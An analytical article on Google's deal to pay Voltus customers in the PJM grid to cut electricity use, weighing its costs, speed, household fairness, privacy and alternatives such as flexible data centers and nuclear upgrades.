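In June, Google cited research estimating that "these types of smart solutions" could save Americans over $100 billion in ten years. Voltus credited the estimate to the Brattle Group, the consultancy that produced *The Untapped Grid*. Brattle prepared the study for GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on grid policy, and the Utilize Coalition, an industry group. Google is a founding member of the coalition, along with Tesla and the home-energy company Renew Home, according to the coalition's *SPAN, Carrier, Tesla and Others Launch Campaign to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026). Coalition members reviewed a draft of the study. Google did not mention this connection in its announcement.

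Hledik and colleagues illustrate the idea with a utility whose new customers pay $450 million a year. If the utility spends $500 million a year to serve them, everyone's rates rise by about 2% to cover the $50 million shortfall. If it spends $30 million on flexibility and that lowers its other costs of serving them to $350 million, it has $70 million left over and rates fall by about 3%.

The main model is a hypothetical utility with a peak of 3,000 megawatts that gains 1,000 megawatts of new demand. Half comes from large sites such as data centers, and half from smaller uses such as electric cars. New equipment costs 30% more than the utility's existing equipment did on average, but new customers pay rates based on the old average. In the flexible version, half of the large-site demand needs no new equipment, because those sites cut their use at peak times or generate their own power. The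 utility also pays for 500 megawatts of batteries, thermostats and other small resources.

| | No new demand | Build for all new demand | Use flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity in use, on average | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate (cents per kWh) | 14.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Time to connect new demand | not applicable | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 5 years |

Hledik and colleagues then scaled the 3.4% rate cut to the whole country. At 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, Americans spend roughly $560 billion a year on electricity. Forecasters expect sales to grow by 20% to 30% by 2030, somewhat less than the one-third growth in the model, so the rate cut shrinks to between 2% and 3%. That would save $11 billion to $17 billion a year, or $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years.

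The ten-year total counts the full savings every year, but utilities would need several years to enroll enough customers, so savings over the next decade would be lower. However, the estimate compares the flexible scenario with one in which demand does not grow. The model's rate cut is larger, at 4.8%, when compared with building for all the new demand.

The size of the rate cut also depends on the price of flexibility. The model's utility pays $50 a year for each kilowatt of small resources, a price that Hledik and colleagues say could reflect contributions from device owners or large technology companies. When they doubled the price to $100, rates still fell. At PJM's July auction price, the 500 megawatts would cost the utility about $53 million a year instead of $25 million. By a rough calculation, that would reduce the rate cut from 3.4% to a little over 2%. If Google pays the whole bill,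 other customers could save more than in the model, even if the flexibility costs more.

Hledik and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it is a poor guide to what the Google agreement will save. The model assumes the utility owns its power plants, but most utilities in PJM buy capacity in the wholesale market. Hledik and colleagues warn that capacity prices may stay high in PJM because demand is growing much faster than supply. The modeled savings also depend partly on data centers cutting their own use, whereas Google is paying other people to cut theirs. In the model, each megawatt of new demand requires half a megawatt of small resources. Nationwide, that comes to 100,000 to 150,000 megawatts, about a hundred times the size of Google's agreement.

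### Speed

Voltus has promised data center developers approvals and construction "years ahead of schedule". The promise is plausible because many customers already own equipment that can use less power, and a new thermostat program can start without anyone building a gas turbine. The Pew Charitable Trusts cite a program that Pacific Gas & Electric launched in California in 2023, which offered to pay 7,500 customers for the use of their home batteries. The utility set it up in six months.

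A larger example also comes from California, which in under three years built up more than 700 megawatts of home batteries that grid operators can call on, according to Hledik and colleagues. That is at least 230 megawatts a year. To add 1,070 megawatts in three or four years, Voltus would need 270 to 360 a year, but it can also recruit factories and other businesses, which are much larger than homes.

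On that schedule, the whole gigawatt would take about as long as a single gas plant, which PJM says takes 44 months. But Voltus can deliver the capacity in stages. Customers who enroll in 2027 can help that year, while a gas plant produces nothing until it is finished. A plant still waiting for a connection or a turbine would take longer. Hledik and colleagues put the lead time for large new generators at more than five years.

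An aggregator can also stop recruiting if demand falls short of the forecast, while a utility cannot easily stop building a plant halfway through. This flexibility is especially valuable in PJM, where utilities cut their forecasts of large loads again this autumn.

Guernsey says the first phase is oversubscribed, which is encouraging, but that phase covers at most a tenth of the total. Without a delivery schedule for the rest, outsiders cannot yet check whether the project is moving faster than a new plant would.

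### Cost compared with gas plants and large batteries

Supporters often cite a cost comparison from the US Department of Energy's January 2025 update to its report on virtual power plants. According to Energy Central, the department estimated the net cost of a new 400-megawatt virtual power plant at $43 per kilowatt-year, compared with $69 for a large battery and $99 for a gas peaker, a plant that runs mainly when demand is high.

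These figures almost certainly come from The Brattle Group's older study *Real Reliability* (2023), which compared the same three options at the same size. Brattle estimated that 60 gigawatts of virtual power plants would save $15 billion to $35 billion over a decade. In the department's figures, a virtual power plant costs $26 less than a battery and $56 less than a gas peaker. Multiplied by 60 gigawatts and ten years, those differences come to about $16 billion and $34 billion. Brattle prepared the 2023 study for Google too, according to the American Public Power Association's *Virtual Power Plants Could Save Utilities $15-$35B in Capacity Investment*.

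The Brattle Group added up capital, fuel and program costs from public data. The gas plant and the battery cost money mostly to build, while the virtual power plant's costs are mostly for recruiting and paying customers. The figures are "net" because they subtract the value of other services the equipment also provides, such as energy. Each option had to be available in the hours when the utility most needed it.

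The table sets these estimates beside two PJM prices.

| | $ per kW-year | $ per MW-day |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual power plant, net cost | 43 | 118 |
| Large battery, net cost | 69 | 189 |
| Gas peaker, net cost | 99 | 271 |
| PJM's July 2026 auction price | 119 | 325 |
| PJM's price limit for its emergency purchase | 203 | 555 |

Very few new plants entered the July auction, although many developers should want to sell a gas peaker's capacity for $119 if they could still build one for $99. Delays explain part of this, but costs have also risen. Powell (2026), in a presentation on energy storage and electricity costs, noted that data center demand has raised the cost of gas plants and lengthened the wait for them. The gap between gas plants and virtual power plants may therefore be wider than the table shows.

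However, Google is unlikely to pay anything close to $43, because a factory that can earn up to $119 per kilowatt through PJM's auction has little reason to accept less from Google. If cutting back costs the factory only $43, the factory and its aggregator keep the difference as profit. In addition, Brattle modeled a group of homes, while Google's project will include factories, whose costs depend on what they have to interrupt.

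Programs elsewhere give some support to the cost argument. pv magazine USA (2025) reported Brattle's estimate that in California, $178 million in payments to homeowners would replace $220 million to $399 million in payments to gas plant operators. IEEFA, a research group that favors clean energy, points to a New England program of thermostats, car chargers and batteries that cut peak demand by 375 megawatts during a June heat wave. IEEFA argues that without the program, customers would probably have had to pay for a mid-size peaker plant that sat idle on most days. That seems reasonable, though less so if the region already had enough spare capacity to avoid building a new plant.

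To apply the cost argument to this agreement, outsiders would need to know what Google pays per accredited megawatt and whether anyone else shares the cost.

### Money for homes and businesses

Google's money goes through Voltus to customers who cut their electricity use. When a utility builds a gas plant, much of the money goes instead to equipment makers, fuel suppliers and the plant's owner. Guernsey told Canary Media that the project gives customers new income, lowers their bills and helps them install batteries.

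At the July auction price, the October expansion would be worth about $127 million a year before Voltus takes its share. Most of that will probably go to businesses. The average site in PJM's emergency program can cut about 420 kilowatts, which would earn roughly $45,000 a year at that price, compared with $108 for a home that can cut one kilowatt. People who do not take part could benefit only through lower rates or a more reliable grid.

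The money is also a net gain only if participants would not have earned it anyway. A factory could join PJM's ordinary demand-response program through another aggregator and earn the auction price. For that factory, Google's contribution is whatever it pays above that price, plus the security of a longer contract. A business that had never considered demand response until Voltus called would gain the whole payment.

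Google and Voltus describe these benefits as local, but they have not said where Voltus will recruit. A payment to a factory in Ohio would not benefit the neighbors of a data center in Virginia. Participants in nearly any virtual power plant get paid, but the claims about how much these participants will get and where they are depend on information the companies have kept private.

### Batteries that would not otherwise be bought

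Batteries take years to earn back their cost, so Voltus expects long contracts to persuade customers to buy them. Supporters assume that many customers would install a battery if they could count on the income.

A battery that starts in June 2027 has known auction prices for only its first two years, which would bring in about $240 per accredited kilowatt. If Google's contract guarantees a price similar to the July price through 2040, a lender can count on about $1,540 over thirteen years, more than six times as much.

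There is less evidence that the extra income will lead customers to buy batteries. California's 700 megawatts show that payments can quickly bring many home batteries into a program, but some of those homeowners may have bought them for backup power or to store solar energy. For Google's project, it would help to know how many customers install a battery after signing with Voltus, but neither company has given a number.

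Even $1,540 per kilowatt may not cover the cost of a battery. A battery that can run for four hours stores four kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of output, so the payments come to about $385 per kilowatt-hour of storage, spread over 13 years and before deducting interest or Voltus's share. If the battery costs more than that, its owner needs electricity bill savings or a higher price from Google to make up the difference.

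## The objection that households give way to data centers

Critics see it as unfair for a rich company to pay other people to use less electricity. A day after the October announcement, Cooter (2026) wrote in *Google will pay you to use less power*, a brief that ran in both Computerworld and Network World, that Google was "just paying people to turn off their appliances" so that others could have the electricity. In *Google Will Pay People to Use Less Electricity*, a reader of the discussion site Drudge Retort posting as LampLighter (2026) understood Google to be telling people to cut back so that it could drain the grid and raise their rates.

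Consumer advocates and state officials have said a lot about data centers in PJM, but none appears to have publicly attacked this agreement as unfair to households. Much of the relevant evidence comes from similar programs elsewhere.

### Cutting back so that a company can use more

Google is adding demand to a grid that is already short of capacity. When a shortage comes, a family's house gets warmer or a factory stops a production line, while the data center keeps running at full power. Latitude Media described Voltus's product as a way for data centers to finance flexibility in the communities around them instead of providing it themselves, which is the arrangement a critic would object to.

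Supporters reply that a household can ignore the offer if it thinks the payment is too small, and that it still benefits if other people's cuts in electricity use prevent a blackout. This is a good answer if Google's data centers would have opened without the agreement. If they open only because of it, the cuts offset demand that the agreement helped create, and people who don't take part are no better off than before.

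In August, the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, welcomed PJM's plan to cut power to data centers without their own capacity before calling on other customers (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). The post was not about Google, and FERC later rejected the plan. But the plan accepted demand response as capacity, and the group objected to data centers that bring no capacity, so its reasoning gives some support to agreements like Google's.

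How the money is divided is harder to defend. Google wants to avoid leaving expensive computing hardware idle, so capacity that lets it open a data center a year earlier could be worth far more to it than the auction price. A homeowner will probably get close to the auction price or less, because other aggregators have no reason to offer more. Both sides can gain while Google keeps most of the benefit. The price is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is happening.

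### How much of the plant will be homes

Google and Voltus have not disclosed what share of the capacity will come from homes. Headlines have emphasized households, including one in TechRadar about Google buying a little power from thousands of them. Even 10,000 homes each cutting their use by one kilowatt would supply less than 1% of the October expansion, or less than 3% if batteries let each home pledge three kilowatts.

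Most of the capacity will therefore probably come from businesses rather than households, at least at first. Shah says typical Voltus customers include a cold storage warehouse that cuts power to its freezers for a couple of hours, a factory that runs a line on Saturday instead of Friday, and a large store that dims some lights and raises its thermostat by a degree.

Employees do not sign the contract, though. When a business moves a production line to Saturday, they have to work on the weekend, while their employer receives the payment. But one manufacturer told Guernsey that Voltus's payments let it keep a shift of workers it had been about to let go, according to Shah. This is a single account, passed on by Voltus's chief executive to a strong supporter of the industry, but it shows that workers can benefit too.

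### Payments to people who need the money

Consumer Reports' *Inside the Energy Affordability Crisis* describes people whose rising electric bills have become unsustainable. A wealthy household can easily turn down a small payment for letting its house get warmer, but one that is behind on its bills may feel it has to accept. It may also blame data centers for part of what it owes.

Neither company has published household rates, but PJM's prices give a rough idea of what a household could earn. A home that can reliably cut one kilowatt earns about $108 a year in capacity payments at the July auction price. If it had also held that cut through all 36 hours of calls to reduce demand around Baltimore in the summer of 2025, it would have earned about $41 more in energy payments. The total is about $149, or roughly $4 for each hour of reduced cooling.

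Voltus takes its share before the household receives anything. Cooter reported that Voltus also offers incentives to electricity resellers, which can pass them on to their customers, so Google's money may pass through two companies before reaching some households.

A payment of this size is unlikely to force anyone into the program. It could still matter to a poor household, which is also a reason not to exclude poor households for their own protection. Shah reported that a church had told Guernsey it stayed open because of Voltus's checks. The money clearly helped, but a church that depends on the checks would find it hard to leave the program if the terms got worse.

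### Turning down cooling in a heat wave

PJM often needs demand response on the days when air conditioning matters most for health. During the record heat of 2 July 2026, it called on about 6,000 megawatts of demand response. Similar programs use home thermostats on such days. *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* (Gearino, 2026) covers one of them, a virtual power plant in Illinois.

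Voltus has promised that thermostat adjustments will be slight and that participants will not notice them, but it gave no temperature data to support this. The best available figures are ten years old and come from Nest, a thermostat maker owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fortune (2016) reported that Nest's program changed the setting by a couple of degrees and that, according to Nest, participants' air conditioners used over 55% less energy on average during an event.

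Raising the thermostat a couple of degrees can produce a saving that large for a short time, but not for a whole evening. Suppose it is 95°F outside and a thermostat normally keeps the house at 75°F. The air conditioner's electricity use is roughly proportional to that 20-degree difference. If Voltus raises the setting to 78°F, the air conditioner stops while the house warms up, which saves a lot of power. Then it has to maintain a 17-degree difference, which takes only about 15% less electricity. To keep saving 55% hour after hour, Voltus would have to let the house drift toward 86°F. This estimate leaves out humidity, sunlight and the heat from people and appliances, and a well-insulated house might not get that warm before the call ended.

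The calls around Baltimore lasted six hours on average. Voltus could keep every home comfortable by dividing the homes into three groups and adjusting each group for two hours. It would then need at least three times as many homes for the same capacity, and the $108 for each home would fall to $36. It might need even more homes, because those that have just finished their turn may use extra power to cool down again. Shorter adjustments therefore mean less pay per home, at least for homes that have only a thermostat to offer.

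Two hours at 78°F is a minor nuisance for a healthy adult, but it could be more serious for an older person in a top-floor apartment that was already too hot. Most thermostat programs let residents override the change, which is the main protection for someone who feels ill. This works less well for people who don't notice that they are overheating, or who would lose their payment by overriding, especially if they need the money.

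Batteries avoid this problem, because a home can run its air conditioner on stored power while drawing less from the grid. Going without demand response also carries a health risk, since a blackout would shut off air conditioning for people who never agreed to take part. But the risk of a blackout does not excuse a badly designed program. Google and Voltus could answer most of the health objection by publishing a maximum indoor temperature, an exemption for people with medical conditions, and a guarantee that households can override a change at no cost. Their public announcements include none of these.

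### Renters and homes without batteries

The payment depends on how much electricity a home can stop drawing from the grid. The table shows payments for three kinds of home before Voltus takes its share, based on the July auction price and PJM's 91% rating for demand response. The size of the apartment's cut is an assumption.

| Home | Cut it can pledge (kW) | Capacity value per year |
|---|---|---|
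| Small apartment with a smart thermostat | 0.3 | $32 |
| House with a smart thermostat | 1 | $108 |
| House with a battery | 3 | $324 |

The battery owner earns ten times as much as the apartment tenant and does not have to put up with a warmer home. The battery costs thousands of dollars, so much of the difference is a return on that investment. But a tenant usually cannot install a battery even if they can afford one, and a household without air conditioning or other equipment that Voltus can adjust earns nothing. All of these households pay for capacity through their electricity rates, so they pay for any increase that data centers cause, whether or not they can join.

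Little evidence is available on who enrolls in such programs. The most relevant example is Sonoma Clean Power, a public utility in California that aims to give away 1,000 smart thermostats. It will use $5 million in state funding and work with community groups to bring in more lower-income customers (Martucci, 2026, *Sonoma Clean Power aims for 1,000 no-cost smart thermostats amid VPP push*). The effort suggests that too few of these customers were joining without help, although it does not show how large the shortfall was.

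Voltus has a financial reason to recruit small homes last, since they cost more to recruit per kilowatt. Google could address much of this objection by paying for free thermostats or for batteries in apartment buildings. *Google's Next Move* (Wood, 2026) reports plans to install new home energy systems under Google's California program with Pacific Gas & Electric. Google has not announced an equivalent for lower-income households in PJM.

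### Consent and privacy

Planetizen's *To power data centers, Google seeks autonomous control of thousands of homes* (2026) reports that under the October deal, Voltus will pay customers to cut their electricity use or to let Voltus cut it for them. This is milder than the article's alarming headline. Voltus operates the software, and neither company has described Google as controlling anyone's thermostat.

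Remote control of home cooling is also common outside this project. Utilities already offer to compensate customers who join voluntary programs (O'Neill, 2026, *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Home's Smart Thermostat*), including discounts for those who give up some control of their air conditioning (Roepel, 2026, *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat*). Besides Google, a partnership of Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home aims to connect such programs to data centers (Kim, 2026, *Your home could help run data centers. How virtual power plants work*).

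Enrollment is consent only if people know what they are agreeing to. Someone who signs up to save money may not know that a data center company is paying, and some people would refuse if they knew. The commitment through 2040 also raises concerns, because many customers will have moved by then and may not be free to leave the program early. In a rented building, a landlord who controls the cooling could join, keep the payment and leave the tenants with warmer rooms.

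The privacy concern comes from the data needed to run the program. Hourly meter readings can show when people are usually at home, and a smart thermostat may record even more. The companies do not explain in their announcements who will see this information, how long Voltus will keep it or whether Google will receive any of it. Google's access is especially important because the company sells Nest thermostats and already has data from many homes.

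PJM makes the problem worse by requiring hourly data from every home with a smart meter. Voltus wants FERC to allow sampling, which would also protect privacy because an aggregator with 10,000 homes might need readings from only a few hundred.

A public program gives residents more say in these choices. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026), which is designing a virtual power plant for the state, scheduled a public meeting in July and invited written comments on its proposal. Google and Voltus negotiated their terms in private, so residents can decline to join but had no opportunity to change the terms.

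### Making data centers easier to approve

Some supporters hope virtual power plants will soften opposition to data centers. Energy Changemakers' *Google Virtual Power Plant Offers New Path for Data Centers* (2026) suggested that deals like the one in June could give communities something tangible instead of promises. Wood wrote that technology companies were looking for ways to ease community opposition, and Cooter called the October agreement a "PR coup" for Google.

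A critic could reasonably say that Google is buying goodwill for little money. The agreement does nothing about a data center's noise or water use, and its neighbors may receive none of the money. But if the capacity is real, it weakens one legitimate reason for refusing a data center, that the grid cannot supply it. Local officials and state regulators can still refuse for other reasons. They could also ask Google to recruit a certain share of participants near the site, which would make its claims of local benefits easier to check.

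The agreement may also end while data centers still need the capacity. Google's Ellen Zuckerman called virtual power plants a key short-term solution, according to *为给数据中心腾出电网容量，谷歌付费让家庭、企业减少用电* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a New York Times report. Google's commitment to Voltus ends in 2040, but a data center that opens in 2030 could easily still be running in 2045. A regulator who approves the data center because of the agreement would need to know who will supply the capacity after 2040.

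## The case for data centers cutting their own use or adding power plants

During a shortage, Google could use less power in its own data centers instead of paying other people to adjust their thermostats and production lines. It could also pay for new power plants. Google is doing some of both. It has promised five utilities that it will cut its own use, but four of them are outside PJM, and three-quarters of the nuclear power it is buying in PJM comes from existing capacity.

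### How a data center cuts its use

Some computing, such as answering a search for a restaurant, cannot wait until the evening peak in electricity demand has passed. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* cites Search, Maps and cloud customers in fields such as health care as reasons a data center can reduce its power use only so far.

Data centers can delay other jobs. Google started by postponing tasks such as processing YouTube videos when the grids in Belgium and Taiwan were strained, and has since extended the practice to machine learning. Training an AI model can take weeks, and the software can save its progress, slow down or stop for a few hours, and then resume. If a 100-megawatt data center uses 40 megawatts for training and halves that during a shortage, its total demand falls by 20%.

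Google can also send a job to a data center elsewhere, which it has done since 2023, according to Latitude Media. During a region-wide shortage, this helps PJM only if the other data center is on a different grid. Moving work from Virginia to Ohio would leave PJM's total demand about the same, though it could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia. A data center can also keep computing at full speed by drawing on its own batteries or generators.

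### What the trials have shown

In 2025, data centers still rarely adjusted their power use to grid conditions. Canary Media's *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* cited a Department of Energy report that had found only one company in the United States doing so, Google. During three grid emergencies in 2024, Google had tested cutting the power used for machine learning with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility. Google called the test a success but did not say how many megawatts it cut or for how long.

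More detailed results come from Emerald AI, a startup whose software adjusts computing jobs to the power available. In Phoenix in 2025, it cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while the most important jobs kept running. It then ran a five-day trial in London on 96 newer chips. In *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, concluded that the software could change the cluster's power use in response to live signals without disrupting critical work. The trial included dozens of realistic AI workloads, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper on the trial from EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities.

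The London trial's 96 chips probably drew around 0.2 megawatts, less than the average site in PJM's emergency program. A far larger test is planned in Manassas, Virginia, where Emerald AI is working with Nvidia and the data center company Digital Realty on a site of nearly 100 megawatts. PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, are taking part in the testing, OneStop ESG reported, and the site was due to open in 2026. This test should provide much better evidence than the early trials because a commercial data center has paying customers who will notice if their jobs run late.

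Emerald AI, which helped write the London white paper, has a product to sell. It lists Nvidia among its backers and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, among its individual investors. The cuts in electricity use are easy to check with a meter, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the computing customers lost anything.

### Google's own gigawatt and the alliance with Nvidia

By March 2026, Google had promised 1 gigawatt of demand response from its own data centers to utilities including Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy (Terrell, 2026). Google limits or postpones part of its machine learning work when the utilities need it to. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell, who heads advanced energy at Google, wrote that these promises help new data centers connect sooner, but that the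 option will be available only at certain locations.

The total is close to the size of the Voltus agreement, but little of it helps PJM. Only one of the five utilities, Indiana Michigan Power, is in the region. DTE's agreement, for a proposed one-gigawatt campus in Michigan, includes 350 megawatts of demand response. If that counts toward Google's total, the other utilities account for about 650 megawatts, and Google has not said how much of that is in Indiana.

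The Michigan figure suggests how flexible a new site can be. Google and DTE plan to combine the 350 megawatts with solar power and storage, so the campus could cut about a third of its demand at a peak and keep the other two-thirds for work that cannot wait.

In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance, which promotes data centers that adjust their power use to suit the grid. According to *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI* (Parker, 2026), the alliance wants utilities to connect such data centers faster and to charge them less when their flexibility avoids an upgrade. In return, the data centers would agree before connecting on when they must cut back and how they must operate in an emergency. The alliance also wants common measures of how quickly, how predictably and for how long a site responds. It has not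 set a megawatt target for its members.

The founders have a commercial interest in faster connections, since Nvidia cannot sell chips to a data center that has no power. Their proposal to measure performance is still useful because PJM's current formula can credit a factory that ignored a call to cut its power use. A utility needs a better test if it is going to connect a data center early because the data center is flexible.

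### How much demand the grid could take

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, contains the best-known estimate of what flexible data centers could achieve. They calculated how much constant new demand each of 22 regional power systems could add without exceeding its recent peak, assuming the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise have gone above it.

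They found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand nationwide if the new customers gave up 0.25% of the electricity they would otherwise use in a year, and 98 gigawatts if they gave up 0.5%. At 0.5%, PJM had room for about 18 gigawatts. Giving up 0.5% is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours a year, although the customers would usually make partial cuts spread over more hours. For comparison, PJM called on customers around Baltimore to cut their use for about 36 hours in the summer of 2025.

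Eighteen gigawatts is three-fifths of the data center growth that PJM projected for 2025 to 2030. But Norris and colleagues offered it as a first estimate. They did not check whether power lines could carry the electricity to the new sites, and they assumed that the system could still meet its past peak demand. PJM's auctions have since fallen short of its reliability requirement, and data centers that opened without promising any flexibility have probably taken some of the spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found.

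In a 2026 model by Hledik and colleagues, rates were lower and connections faster partly because large sites cut their power use at peaks. The model used a hypothetical utility, so it supports the idea behind the Duke estimate but doesn't confirm the 18 gigawatts for PJM.

Brief cuts also don't reduce the energy needed during the rest of the year. PJM's demand averaged 92.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Another 18 gigawatts of almost constant demand would raise that average by 19%, and existing plants would have to burn more fuel to supply it.

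### Whether paying other customers is cheaper

Google's Amanda Peterson Corio told Utility Dive in June that paying other customers is often faster and cheaper than idling chips. She acknowledged that some AI training might be flexible, but said Google wanted to bring "all resources to bear from the system".

Google has not published figures to support this, so the estimate here is rough. If each megawatt of demand powers $30 million of computing hardware that Google replaces after five years, the hardware costs $6 million a year, or about $685 an hour, whether or not it is running. Lost sales could be worth more than the hardware, so the table also shows a case in which an idle hour costs three times as much. Getting other customers to cut a megawatt costs about $108,000 a year at the July auction price and PJM's 91% rating for demand response.

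| Hours idle in a year | Cost per MW, hardware only | Cost per MW, three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | $25,000 | $74,000 |
| 100 | $68,000 | $205,000 |
| 200 | $137,000 | $411,000 |

On these assumptions, Google would have saved money by idling its own chips for the 36 hours of calls around Baltimore. Paying others becomes cheaper only after about 158 hours a year, or 53 hours in the more expensive case. PJM's energy payments strengthen the case for idling, because a customer with two hours' notice can ask for up to $1,100 per megawatt-hour, well above the $685 that the idle hardware costs.

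The calculation covers only work that can stop. A failed search or a hospital's lost connection would cost far more than the hardware, and a large training run may lose more time when it restarts. Google also has to plan for a bad year, when PJM might call for much more than 36 hours of cuts. Even so, the claim that the agreement is "cheaper" is doubtful for Google's most flexible computing. It is much more plausible once Google has used up that flexibility and would have to interrupt customers.

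The argument about speed is stronger. At $6 million a year per megawatt, putting the hardware in service a week sooner is worth about $115,000 per megawatt, slightly more than a year of demand response costs. If a utility connects a data center even a month early because of the Voltus agreement, the agreement could pay for itself several times over. But Google says flexibility in its own power use also gets data centers connected sooner, so the choice depends partly on which promise a particular utility will accept.

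### The market monitor's case for new power plants

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, says PJM does not have enough capacity for the data centers that want to connect and will not in the foreseeable future. It calculates that existing and forecast data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, Utility Dive (2026) reported. It concludes that data centers should bring their own new generation, from plants whose location and operating hours reasonably match the data centers' demand.

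Monitoring Analytics prefers that large data centers wait in a queue until PJM has enough capacity to serve them, with a fast track for those that bring new power plants. It would also accept letting a data center connect without new generation if the data center agreed to lose power before any existing demand response customer, without payment. Monitoring Analytics objects to the "pretense" that a data center provides a service by giving up power that the grid never had available for it.

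PJM's rejected plan for new data centers resembled the second option, but it would have paid them for each cut and accepted demand response as new capacity. The monitor's version is harsher on data centers and would give them a stronger reason to add power plants. It also suits companies that can pause their training runs, since they could connect early and accept the interruptions.

For the emergency purchase of capacity, Monitoring Analytics proposed a separate auction for data centers. PJM would first hold its normal auction without them. It would then match each data center with new power plants, and the two sides would sign a 15-year contract directly. If the data center never opened, other customers would owe nothing. Monitoring Analytics argues that most competing proposals treat those customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers". Only new generation could compete in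 the separate auction, so Voltus would have nothing to sell.

#### Demand response as capacity

Monitoring Analytics has doubted for years that demand response belongs in the capacity market. Since 2014 it has recommended instead that customers who use less at the peak pay for less capacity, and that PJM immediately lower its forecast to match. A factory that cut its peak use from 10 megawatts to 6 would keep the savings, but nobody could sell the 4-megawatt reduction as capacity.

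Google could still pay the factory to use less power after that change, but Voltus could not deliver accredited megawatts, the central product of the agreement, to the utility that serves Google.

If PJM keeps demand response in the market, Monitoring Analytics wants it to meet obligations closer to those of a power plant. Customers would have to offer their cuts in the energy market every day and respond to prices, instead of waiting for an emergency. They would also have to guarantee a specific reduction and tell PJM exactly where on the grid it would happen. The recommendation about responding to prices also calls for customers to be available in every hour of the year. PJM has partly adopted that recommendation but none of the others.

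Many of these complaints are about PJM's rules rather than what factories and batteries can do, and stricter rules could fix them without excluding demand response. A more fundamental problem is that a data center uses electricity all year, and a factory that pauses for a few dozen hours offsets very little of that use. But PJM's auction shortfall is a shortage of capacity at times of high risk, so requiring a data center to add a plant that matches its demand around the clock could make it buy more than is needed to fix the shortfall.

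Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, which owns the country's largest nuclear fleet, argued in August that the country would never build a data economy if every data center had to wait for a new plant. He said existing plants could supply the early phase, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Constellation sells power from existing plants, so the argument suits its business. The argument also does not rebut the monitor's main point that a plant already serving other customers cannot also serve a data center without leaving somebody short of power at the peak.

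### What Google's nuclear agreement adds

Two months later, Google signed two agreements with Constellation. The first is a 20-year power purchase agreement. Constellation will spend over $4.3 billion on 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to raise their combined output by 890 megawatts. The work includes better turbines, steam generators and digital controls. Constellation expects to finish the first upgrade by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Corio (2026) wrote in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* that all 890 megawatts would be available before the end of 2032.

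The second agreement covers 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing PJM plants for 15 years. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, reported that the companies want to keep those plants economically viable. This would preserve supply if the plants were otherwise likely to close, but that seems doubtful now because PJM's capacity price is at its cap and average energy prices rose by about 50% in 2025. The contract protects Constellation if prices later collapse, but for now it adds no megawatts to the grid.

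The 890 megawatts are physically new, but it is less certain that they depend on Google. The investment is about $4.8 million per megawatt. Each added megawatt would earn about $413,000 a year from energy if it ran 93% of the time at PJM's average 2025 energy price of $50.73 per megawatt-hour, plus about $114,000 a year at the July auction price. The upgrades would pay for themselves in a little over nine years, before interest, fuel and other operating costs.

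Constellation might therefore have made some of the upgrades anyway, or found another buyer. Amazon had agreed days earlier to support 190 megawatts of added capacity at a Constellation plant in Maryland. But relying for nine years on prices that have risen so quickly would be risky, and Google's contract removes much of that risk. The contract probably led to some upgrades that would not have happened otherwise and brought others forward.

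How the nuclear upgrades compare with Voltus depends on whether the grid needs capacity or energy. At PJM's 96% rating for nuclear plants, the upgrades would count as about 854 megawatts of accredited capacity, compared with 1,170 for Voltus if all of it is accredited. But the upgrades would supply about 7.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If PJM called on all of Voltus's customers for 36 hours, they would cut their use by about 46,000 megawatt-hours, less than 1% of that amount.

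### Google's other power plants

Google has announced a project in PJM that combines solar panels with lithium-ion and zinc batteries. It will help supply local data centers, including one that Google plans in West Virginia, according to Google's *Our new partnership brings long-duration energy storage to West Virginia* (2026), which does not give the project's size. The batteries will matter most for capacity, since solar panels produce nothing before dawn on a winter morning.

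Google has also supported new gas power outside PJM. In October 2025 it agreed to buy most of the electricity from Broadwing, a planned 400-megawatt gas plant with carbon capture in Decatur, Illinois. The plant would add supply, and having a long-term buyer should make it easier to finance. But Decatur is in MISO, the neighboring grid region, so Broadwing would do little to ease PJM's shortage. The same is true of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which Google is helping to restart and should provide more than 600 megawatts.

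### Where the options combine and where they compete

Voltus plans to deliver its first capacity in 2027, while Constellation will finish its reactor upgrades in stages from 2028 to 2032. Google could use Voltus to cover a data center's first few years and rely more on the reactors later. The reactors would also supply energy in the thousands of hours when Voltus's customers are using power normally.

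A data center with flexible computing can relieve an overloaded substation beside it by cutting its own use, whereas Voltus's customers may be hundreds of miles away. At its Fort Wayne data center, Google has agreed both to cut its own demand and to transfer accredited capacity from renewable projects to Indiana Michigan Power.

Suppose a new 100-megawatt data center has to match its demand with 94 accredited megawatts. If it can reliably turn down 20 megawatts of training, and PJM gives those cuts the usual 91% rating, they count for about 18 accredited megawatts. Voltus would then need customers who could cut 83 megawatts, instead of the 103 it would need if Google left its own computers running.

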